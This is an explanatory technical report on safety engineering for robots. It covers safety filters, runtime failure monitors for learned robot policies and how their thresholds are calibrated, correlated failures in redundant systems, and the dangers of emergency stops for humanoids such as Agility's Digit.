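A safety filter alters a command only when the command would take the robot out of a set of states known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets. The constraint set C_A contains every state in which nothing bad is happening, such as every state in which a truck isn't touching an obstacle. The safe set C_S is smaller, because it leaves out states in which a collision has become inevitable. For a truck at distance *d* from an obstacle, moving towards it at speed *v* and able to brake at *a*, the safe set contains the states in which

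*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0.

The quantity *h* is the distance that would remain after full braking. If *x*(*t*) is the truck's state at time *t*, the filter must ensure that

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ C_S ⟹ *x*(*t*) ∈ C_S for all *t* ≥ *t*₀.

In words, a truck that starts in the safe set must stay in it for ever. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner wanted. If *u*_des is the planner's command, the filter chooses the *u* that minimises

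‖*u* − *u*_des‖².

Suppose a truck is 1.2 m from a pallet, moving at 1.5 m/s, and can brake at 1.0 m/s² without delay. It needs 1.125 m to stop, so it is still in the safe set. The planner commands constant speed, but after a tenth of a second at that speed, the truck would be 1.05 m from the pallet and could no longer stop in time. The filter therefore brakes at about 0.5 m/s² during that tenth of a second, just enough to keep the truck in the safe set. A Simplex system would instead switch to the full 1.0 m/s².

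The truck is now at the edge of the safe set, so the filter must brake at full strength in the next step if the planner still doesn't slow down. Many filters therefore intervene earlier by limiting how quickly *h* may shrink as it approaches zero. These are called control barrier functions, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on an F-16 jet.

For a machine with many joints, designers often can't calculate the whole safe set in advance. The robot's computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state a command would lead to, and accept the command only if the manoeuvre ends safely, for example at a standstill. The longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more any error in the model of the robot matters.

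Researchers disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with Simplex switching and recommend filters as a remedy. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) attribute chatter to filters and say Simplex is limited mainly by how tightly designers can calculate the set of recoverable states. They give a mobile robot several simple controllers and calculate this set as conditions change. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

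### When the estimate of the state is wrong

The safety condition applies to the robot's true state, but a filter has only an estimate of it. Suppose the truck is moving at 1.8 m/s and the perception model places the pallet 2.0 m away. The truck needs 1.62 m to stop, so the filter lets it continue. If the pallet is really 1.2 m away, the truck would hit it at about 0.9 m/s even with full braking from that moment.

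In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) note that existing safety filters assume that the robot's state is either known perfectly or estimated with known accuracy. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The network had been trained on images from clear mornings. Rain began after 20 seconds. The position estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 trials. The aircraft had no safety filter, but a filter using the same estimates would have had the same wrong position.

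Their remedy is to choose movements that always leave the robot able to reach a place where it is safe without the perception model. A delivery drone, for example, could land in an empty field, since it doesn't need to detect obstacles once it is on the ground. A warehouse truck's safety scanner reduces the same problem by bypassing the perception model.

### How much independence is worth

The main numerical argument for two separate parts assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that each part misses a hazard once in 1,000 times. If the misses are independent, both parts miss the same hazard once in a million times. In general,

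P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If the second part also misses a tenth of the cases that the first part misses, both miss once in 10,000 times (1/1,000 × 1/10). That is 100 times as often as if their misses were independent, although neither part has become less reliable.

| Share of the first part's misses that also defeat the second | Both miss |
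|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

With a 10% overlap in their misses, making the second part better at catching hazards that the first already detects achieves almost nothing. Even if it caught all of them, both parts would still miss a hazard one time in 10,000.

It takes a lot of data to show that the two parts rarely miss the same hazards. To establish with 95% confidence that the second part misses less than 1% of the hazards the first part misses, engineers would have to observe about 300 misses by the first part and find that the second caught the hazard every time. If the first part misses one hazard in 1,000, they would need about 300,000 hazards to observe that many misses.

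When both parts fail at once, the cause is often something they share. If both use one camera, low sun can hide a pedestrian from both. If both are learned models trained on the same images, and those images include no stepladders, both may fail to recognize one. If both computers share a power supply, a voltage surge can reach both. If that supply fails, a robot that needs its motors for a controlled stop loses its failsafe along with its ability to move.

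Separate sensors don't guarantee independence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) reports correlated errors among neural networks for perception, and concludes that designers can't assume independence even when the networks use different sources of data. The result doesn't apply directly to physically different sensors, such as a camera and a radar.

### When a better driver weakens the monitor

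Training can also change how well the two parts complement each other. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. They saved the network at five stages of training, ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, and then replayed the crashes with the monitor on. The table compares two of the versions in the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

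| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version of the network drove better on its own, but the car crashed more often when the network and monitor worked together. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and more of the remaining ones were too difficult for the monitor. This happened at all four traffic levels. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as before would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across these levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

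Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was immature and unrealistically dangerous, so the experiment shows only that the effect can happen. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so its false alarms couldn't cause accidents. They conclude that engineers must test the network and the monitor together whenever the network changes.

This seems to contradict Hobbs and colleagues, who say one advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes. That holds if the monitor provably keeps the robot in a set of safe states whatever the controller commands. But if the monitor catches only a measured share of hazards, a new controller can change that share by creating different hazards. The proof also depends on assumptions about sensors and brakes, so a robot among people may need both a proof and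 measurements.

### Digit's safety controllers

Digit, a two-legged humanoid for factories and warehouses, got its separate safety system in stages. Its maker, Agility Robotics, says in *Built for the Real World* that the third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop, so a person had to notice the danger and press the button in time.

Agility then added an external safety controller. It was separate from Digit's main computer, but it also depended on a communication link, and Digit would fall if the link had problems. The company next put a safety controller inside the robot. This dedicated industrial computer can intervene when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a controlled (category 1) stop and a handheld control unit for the customer's staff.

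Agility says that even this wasn't enough to guarantee the safety of people around the robot. Every Digit it has deployed works inside a workcell, an area with physical barriers that keep employees away when the robot's movement or balance could endanger them. Mint reports that one works in a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The onboard controller addresses faults in the software that moves Digit, but a halted humanoid is heavy and can still lose its balance. The barrier protects people outside it and doesn't depend on a perception model or a correct estimate of Digit's state.

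In its account, Agility doesn't give a failure rate or a performance level for the onboard controller. The company plans to let its fifth-generation robot work without barriers at a safe distance from people, using onboard software to detect them.

### Too little context

Critics object that a separate stopping part stops the robot too often because it lacks the context to tell hazards from harmless situations. Jackson and colleagues develop this objection for self-driving cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of typical conditions), but argue that a conventional one can't be all three.

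One example is a monitor that uses lidar to decide when to brake a car in falling snow. If it brakes when a few laser pulses return from nearby, snowflakes will stop the car. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the pulses return from nearby, it can miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer. A program that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could solve the problem, but it might be too complex to verify.

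Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller do the difficult work and the monitor check it, as in Sha's sorting example. The controller selects lidar readings that show a clear path and sends them to the monitor with its proposed action. Each reading carries a digital signature from the sensor, so the controller can't forge one. The controller can leave out readings from snowflakes, but the remaining readings must cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The monitor checks the signatures, distances and density without needing to recognise snow. They built a version for a race car performing a model of this task and formally verified the check. However, the sensor must still be trustworthy, and a laser pulse that passes through a glass door would count as evidence of a clear path.

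A simpler solution is to accept some unnecessary stops where they do little harm. Koopman and his co-authors note that a simple checker might leave more space around obstacles and keep a vehicle out of a narrow alley. A warehouse operator can widen the aisles to provide that space, but a car on a public road has to use the streets as they are.

Better timing can also reduce unnecessary interventions. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

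Some robot makers want more communication between the two parts. Amit Goel, who works on robotics at the chip maker Nvidia, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must exchange information often and with much more context. This could reduce unnecessary stops, but it also gives a faulty motion model more ways to influence the stopping part. Koopman's test of the malicious doer applies to each message. A request to slow down can't cancel a stop, and the monitor can check signed lidar readings. But if the monitor accepts an unsupported claim that the path is clear, the motion model can prevent a stop.

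## Can a robot tell that it has left its training data?

A robot can only estimate indirectly whether it has left its training data. A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's inputs and behaviour while it works and raises an alarm when they look unreliable. At each step, the monitor computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The score may measure how far an input is from the training data, how much several predictions differ, or how abruptly the robot's plans change. These scores tend to rise on out-of-distribution inputs, but the monitor can still raise false alarms and miss failures.

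### Distance in feature space

A small camera movement changes almost every pixel, so monitors usually compare images by their features rather than pixel by pixel. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its output. Each training image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and these points form a cloud. An input far from the cloud is probably unfamiliar.

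The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the cloud into account. Let *f* be the features of the new input, *μ* the average features of the training data, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared distance is

*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*², is 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2), because the two features usually rose and fell together in training.

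*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to VLAs. It uses the features just before the model's last layer, where there is one set for each movement in the planned action chunk. It computes a separate *μ* and Σ for each position in the chunk and takes the largest distance as the score. These models start each chunk from random numbers, which also affect the features, so the monitor always uses the same numbers. Preparing the statistics took about an hour per model on one task and required access to the fine-tuning data.

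A monitor based on feature distance can miss differences that the network's features don't capture. If the network gives a stepladder almost the same features as a pallet from the training data, the monitor will classify the stepladder as familiar.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes random network distillation, which measures unfamiliarity without a distance formula. The method uses two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and engineers train the second to reproduce the first's outputs on data from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more on unfamiliar data because the second network wasn't trained on it.

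### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points. They learn similar answers for familiar inputs, but nothing in their training makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. If *M* models predict the movements *a*₁ to *a*_M, with average *ā*, their disagreement is the variance

(1/*M*) [(*a*₁ − *ā*)² + … + (*a*_M − *ā*)²]

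For example, on a familiar scene, five models might output sideways gripper movements of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 cm, which have a variance of 0.004. On an unfamiliar scene, they might output 2, −3, 5, 0 and 1 cm, which have a variance of 6.8.

Ensembles of large policies take a lot of memory and compute. π0.5 has 3.6 billion parameters, so five copies would have 18 billion. The models can also share gaps in their training data.

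Another method takes less computation. It draws many plans from one model and measures how much they vary, but this variance can be misleading. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, and half its sampled plans pass 9 cm to the left and half 9 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 9 cm, although every plan avoids the obstacle. If the plans were instead spread evenly between those two positions, many would hit the obstacle, yet the standard deviation would fall to 5.2 cm.

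Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, which measures how evenly the plans are spread over intervals, or bins. If bin *i* holds a share *p*_i of the plans, the entropy is −Σ *p*_i ln *p*_i. It is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for plans split equally between two bins and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for plans spread evenly over eight, so the dangerous case now gets the higher score.

Disagreement among a model's outputs doesn't always give a useful warning. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) made small random changes to a model's input image and measured how much its actions varied. They evaluated this signal by AUROC, the probability that a step shortly before a failure gets a higher score than an earlier step. The signal scored 0.496, and guessing gives 0.5.

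### Inconsistent action plans

A policy usually carries out only part of each action chunk before it computes the next one. If it plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. In familiar situations the two plans usually match over those moments, but a failing policy often produces one conflicting plan after another.

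VLA-FAIL includes a score that divides the average gap between the overlapping parts of successive plans by the range of the planned movement. A 1 cm gap scores 0.1 in a 10 cm movement but 1 in a 1 cm movement, because the same gap matters more in slow, precise work. The monitor averages the score over time, since even a sound policy occasionally changes its plan.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier monitor, Sentinel, which samples many plans at each step and compares the whole set with the previous one. This requires more computation, and it can produce a high score when the policy commits to one of two good routes, because half the previous plans disappear.

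Neither method detects a robot that consistently carries out the wrong plan, such as placing an object in the wrong spot. In simulated tests made up mostly of such failures, Sentinel's consistency score caught only 44% of them. Sentinel also sends video of the robot to a commercial vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and asks it whether the task is progressing. This raised the share of failures caught to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. One such model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, so Agia and colleagues use these models only for failures that don't require an immediate response.

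### Adding up evidence

A slight problem may never produce a high score at any single step. Sentinel therefore adds up the inconsistency scores *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on from the start of the run:

*η*_t = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*_t

Suppose a successful run has 20 steps, with an average score of 1.0 and occasional peaks of 3. A jittery arm that scores 1.5 at every step never exceeds the normal peaks, but with a threshold of 25 for the sum of the scores, it triggers an alarm at step 17.

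A running sum also rises because time passes. In the same example, a stuck arm that scores a normal 1.0 per step triggers the alarm at step 26, because a successful run would already have ended. The alarm is correct, but a timer could also have raised it. Römer and colleagues found that running sums detected failed runs mainly by their length, and therefore late. They instead add up only the most recent scores, which still smooths out brief peaks. When they used only the latest score, the monitor flagged most successful runs as failures.

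### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from successful runs alone. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. They take the highest score from each recorded run, sort these 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

To see why this works, consider the peak score of one more successful run. If this run comes from the same conditions as the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability is 5%. In general, with *n* runs and a limit of *α*, engineers use the peak score with rank

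*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The method is crude when there are few runs. With 20 runs and a 5% limit, *k* is 20, so the highest peak sets the threshold and a single odd run can make the monitor insensitive. With fewer than 19 runs, *k* is larger than *n*, and no recorded peak is high enough to guarantee the 5% limit. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both calibrated their physical tests on 10 runs, where even the highest peak cannot guarantee a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

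The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With a particular set of 99 runs, the true rate will typically be between about 3% and 7%.

The peak matters because a run contains many steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 92% of 50-step runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of individual steps, and their best monitor averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run on unaltered images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 such runs.

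### What the threshold does not guarantee

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses. A monitor that gave each run a random score would also meet the 5% limit but catch only about 5% of failures. To limit misses, engineers would need a representative sample of failed runs, which is dangerous or expensive to collect on many robots.

The limit also holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it is least reliable when conditions change, which is when an OOD monitor is most needed. For example, if a warehouse changes its lighting, every run's score may rise, and the monitor could flag all of them.

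Combining monitors can also change the limit. If two monitors each have a limit of 5% and either can trigger an alarm, the combined limit is 10%. If both must agree, the limit stays at 5%, but the pair misses any failure that either monitor misses.

Even with a 5% false alarm rate, a robot that completes 200 tasks a day would raise about ten false alarms daily. How much of a burden they are depends on what the robot does after each one.

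### Novelty is not failure

The main objection to OOD monitors is that unfamiliar input is not the same as failure. The drone, for example, could safely miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed. A robot may also handle a new cup well and then drop one it has picked up hundreds of times.

In a simulation where two mobile robots close a box, Agia and colleagues showed how many false alarms this can cause. After the team changed the box's size and proportions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but three monitors that compared image features with those of earlier successful runs flagged every one of these successes. With familiar boxes, the same monitors had flagged only 2% to 5% of successful runs. They correctly detected that the boxes were new, but an operator who relied on them would have halted every successful run. With the changed boxes, Sentinel's consistency score flagged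 7% of the successes and caught 99% of the failures.

Failures in familiar conditions also happen, as when the Toyota policy froze instead of turning over a cup.

Researchers have tried to predict task failure directly. Some look for signals that correlate with failure more closely than unfamiliarity does, and that can be calibrated using only successful runs. Others train a model on recorded failures.

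| Monitor | Main signal | Needs failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (2024) | Running sum of plan inconsistency, plus questions about video | No |
| SAFE (2025) | Failure score learned from the policy's features | Yes |
| FIPER (2025) | Unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions | No |
| VLA-FAIL (2026) | Mahalanobis distance or plan inconsistency | No |
| SAFECAST (2026) | As SAFE, with altered scenes and instructions added | Yes |
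| Hide-and-Seek (2026) | Learned score that locates the failure within a run | Yes |

### Monitors calibrated on successful runs

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on a physical mobile robot that had to push a chair to a target position. They used ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the policy's plans | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
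| Sentinel's consistency score | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Questions to GPT-4o about video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (score and GPT-4o) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Twenty runs are too few to rank these methods reliably. The times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning an operator would get before a failure. Agia and colleagues say Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't meant to predict them.

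FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, is designed to warn earlier. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the sampled plans also have high entropy. The team tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They caused failures by changing block sizes, target positions or the way the rope lay.

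FIPER was tested against four other monitors, including Sentinel's consistency score. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. FIPER averaged 78%, and the best competitor averaged 69%. On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 35% for that competitor. FIPER did best on the chair task, with 96%. On the two block tasks, it scored slightly below one of the simpler monitors.

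The results depend heavily on how the team set the threshold:

| FIPER's threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole run | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varies over time, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Varies over time, calibrated separately at each step | 92% | 35% | 30% |

In its main result, FIPER predicts 92% of failures, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the threshold used. That threshold is calibrated separately for each step, so false alarms can accumulate over a run. The guarantee covers the other two thresholds, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions, and the tests included unfamiliar conditions. For both FIPER and its competitors, Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and the number of recent scores that worked best across the same five tasks used for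 testing. All the monitors might therefore do somewhat worse on a new task.

A false-alarm rate of 35% would be impractical on a robot that rarely fails. If a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would catch about 18 of those failures and raise about 343 false alarms in the other 980 runs, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. At the threshold that catches 59% of failures, it would raise about 12 correct alarms and 127 false ones.

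### VLA-FAIL on physical tasks

Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL to be fast enough to monitor large policies. It raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the plan inconsistency exceeds its threshold. It increased the time π0.5 takes to compute an action chunk from 77 to 78 milliseconds. Monitors that draw 32 plans at each step were too slow to run live in these tests, so the team applied them to recordings.

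The team tested VLA-FAIL with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, in about 80 runs per physical task. They calibrated each threshold on 20 successful runs with a 5% limit. Results for five of the six tasks were:

| Task | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| Drawer | 69% | 33% | 96% | 7% |
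| Kitchen | 89% | 12% | 100% | 14% |
| Stack T | 66% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Mixer | 33% | 0% | 92% | 17% |

The share of failures caught ranges from a third to all of them, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. The 33% false-alarm rate on the drawer task is far above 5%. Part of the gap may be because the limit for two monitors together is 10% and a threshold based on 20 runs is imprecise. Some of the false-alarm rates come from very few runs, because the team had already used 20 successes for calibration. The 17% for X-VLA on the mixer task, for example, is probably a single false alarm.

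Plan inconsistency and the Mahalanobis distance complement each other. Plan inconsistency worked well when the arm made jerky movements, as on the blocks task. The Mahalanobis distance worked better when a policy repeated the same failed attempt or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the situation, and it usually gave an earlier warning. But on the mixer task with π0.5, the entropy score from FIPER caught 77% of failures with 1% false alarms, compared with 33% of failures for VLA-FAIL.

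Seligmann and colleagues combine warning delay and precision into one number across all possible thresholds, instead of reporting warning times in seconds. Lower numbers are better. With X-VLA on the simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks, VLA-FAIL averaged 0.18, the entropy score 0.20 and Sentinel's consistency score 0.31. With π0.5, the entropy score did better, at 0.43 against 0.47.

### Learning from failed runs

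SAFE trains a small network to estimate the risk of failure from a VLA's internal features. The network learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, and conformal calibration then sets a threshold that varies over time. Both steps usually rely on runs in familiar conditions, a weakness that Rajaprakash and colleagues built SAFECAST to address.

They therefore added runs with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. On their physical Franka arm, the training data for π0 consisted of 23 successes and 53 failures, of which 26 came from the altered conditions. They then tested the monitors with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions.

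SAFECAST separated failures from successes better than SAFE. The area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms was 0.38 with SAFECAST and 0.26 with SAFE for π0, and 0.67 and 0.55 for π0-FAST. These areas come from nine threshold settings, and a detector that always predicts failure gets 0, so the usual value of 0.5 for guessing doesn't apply.

Another measure is less encouraging. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged it over the nine settings:

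| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

For π0, always predicting failure scored a higher F1 (0.73) than either monitor. This is partly a weakness of F1, which does not count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that stopped every run would be useless, but if a share *p* of runs fails, it scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. Even so, the monitors' average scores of 0.41 and 0.54 show that both missed many failures or raised many false alarms at typical settings.

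SAFE also labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot worked normally until the last few seconds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches the monitor to treat normal movements as warnings. The team trains its monitor to give the most suspicious step of a failed run a higher score than any step of a successful one. They also train it to keep scores low before the sharpest rise in a failed run and high afterwards. Nobody has to mark the moment of failure by hand. The team reports balanced accuracy up to 11.7% above that of the best competing classifier, and alarms close to when people judged that the failure began.

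### Failure prediction under distribution shift

Unfamiliar conditions can also mislead a monitor that predicts failure. Mahato and Ren tested this in simulation with the policy OpenVLA. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained a simple monitor on OpenVLA's internal activity during those runs. The monitor's AUROC was 0.972 with the rectangle but 0.689 when they shifted the image instead.

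The higher figure is probably inflated, because the training and test runs began from the same starting positions. The lower one is better than guessing, so the monitor had learned something more general than the rectangle. A third change, to the image's colours, produced no failures in 100 runs, compared with 43 on unaltered images. Mahato and Ren do not explain this odd result, which is a reason to treat their other figures with some caution.

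Monitors that measure how unfamiliar an input is can also be less accurate on new tasks. Park and colleagues report that, with OpenVLA in simulation, a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 67% on tasks represented in its data and 51% on new tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of a monitor that measured the distance to the nearest recorded examples fell from 76% to 64%.

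In SAFECAST, training on altered scenes made failure prediction more robust. This suggests a partial remedy, but engineers have to anticipate the alterations. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still fall under changes their data don't represent, and that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under an arbitrary shift. They also got better results by training the monitor in simulation and calibrating it on physical runs than by using physical runs alone, which could reduce the number of real failures needed for training.

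Like success rates, these predictions are about whether the robot will complete its task, not whether someone will get hurt. A robot can complete its task after knocking over a glass, and a monitor calibrated on successful runs would classify that run as normal. Predicting safety violations would require different labels, such as collisions or excessive force, and examples near people would be especially hard to collect. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL offers no formal safety guarantee and can't be the only safeguard for robots working around people.

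## When is stopping itself dangerous?

Stopping is dangerous when a robot needs power to stay upright or in the air, or when it stops where it endangers others. Most interlocks are designed on the assumption that a stationary machine is safe. This is true of a pallet truck, which stands on its wheels while spring-applied brakes hold it in place. Other machines have a different safe state, and some must keep moving to reach it.

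| Machine | Effect of cutting the power | Safer end state |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet truck | The brakes hold it in place | Standing still |
| Drone | It falls | On the ground, away from people and traffic |
| Car on a road | It comes to a halt and may block a lane | Parked out of traffic |
| Two-legged robot | It may fall over | Sitting or kneeling |

A drone that lost power at 30 m would hit the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Hovering prevents the fall only until the battery runs down. If the drone has lost its position estimate, wind can carry it towards a building while its controls hold it level.

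### Why a humanoid falls

A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting the torque in its joints. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, so these corrections end. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid pole that pivots at the ankles, with its centre of mass at height *ℓ*. If it starts with a small lean *θ*₀, the lean after *t* seconds is approximately

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*ℓ*)),

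where *g* is 9.81 m/s². With *ℓ* = 1 m, a lean of 2° grows to 5° in half a second and to about 23° in a full second. A robot in the middle of a step has less time because it is already moving and has only one foot on the floor. Its knees may also give way, unless brakes lock them.

A humanoid's fall can be violent. Digit 5, Agility Robotics' latest humanoid, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, as much as a 10 kg load dropped from more than 11 m. The top of a rigid pole of Digit's height would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, and the pole could strike anyone within 1.8 m of its base.

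Makers of humanoids told Mint in July 2026 that they knew of no one a humanoid robot had seriously hurt or killed. But few humanoids work near people so far, so this is weak evidence about the risk. Some companies avoid the risk of falling by using wheels. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot will not fall.

### Controlled stops and planned falls

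The truck's safety circuit stops the truck when it loses the signal, so a cut cable is harmless, but the same rule can make a humanoid fall. Digit used to fall when it had trouble communicating with its external safety controller, and Agility Robotics says this created new risks that the company had not accounted for. Agility doesn't explain why Digit fell, but a safety circuit that cut power whenever the link failed would have this effect.

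Agility's remedy was a category 1 stop, which the robot performs when it loses communication or when someone presses the emergency stop button. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling. A walking robot may have to take another step to do this, so its stopping distance depends on where its feet are when the signal arrives.

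A robot that has stopped moving may still be unsafe to power off. A stopped robot arm can lose power safely because its brakes hold the joints, but a humanoid that has stopped upright may need power to balance. It must reach a posture it can hold without power before the power goes off.

A controlled stop also requires working motors, sensors and software, but a faulty motor may be the reason for stopping. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, a leg motor that goes limp is fail-safe as a component but can make the whole robot fail-unsafe. The robot needs enough control left to reach a stable posture, or a way to fall with less harm.

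David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding on its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1, the robot will first try to recover its balance. If it can't, it will collapse straight down onto itself. This keeps it close to its own feet, whereas a robot that topples stiffly can hit a person almost two metres away. Reger gave no test results, and it is unclear how well the manoeuvre works when the robot is walking fast or carrying a load.

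Synapticon's *The Robot Out of the Cage* (2026) also argues that reducing torque at the wrong moment makes a humanoid unstable. The company proposes guided falls and safety zones that change with the predicted direction of a fall. Synapticon sells motion controllers for this purpose, so its page is better evidence of what suppliers are developing than of how well these methods work.

### Kneeling when a person comes close

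Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It uses sensors and software to look for people, and it can walk around them, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone gets too close.

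If a person is some distance away, Digit moves aside or stands still to let them pass, and it may sit if the person comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. This differs from the usual approach of switching a robot off and restarting it. Kneeling or sitting lowers the centre of mass, so a later fall would release less energy and reach less far. If the posture is stable without power, the robot can then switch off its motors.

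Kneeling takes time, though. Suppose Digit needs two seconds to detect a person and kneel, and the person keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.2 m in that time, so Digit would have to start reacting when they were 5 m away to keep them outside the 1.8 m that a falling robot could reach. Someone who comes round a corner may first appear much closer than that. Tangermann doesn't say how long kneeling takes, and a promotional video can't show how often the movement fails.

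Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. Agility has a strong commercial reason to try to make them safe. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. The company expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to make the robot generally available by the end of that year.

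### A draft standard for robots that balance

No international standard yet covers this type of robot specifically. The draft, ISO 25785-1, deals with industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, because the danger comes from how they balance rather than from a human shape.

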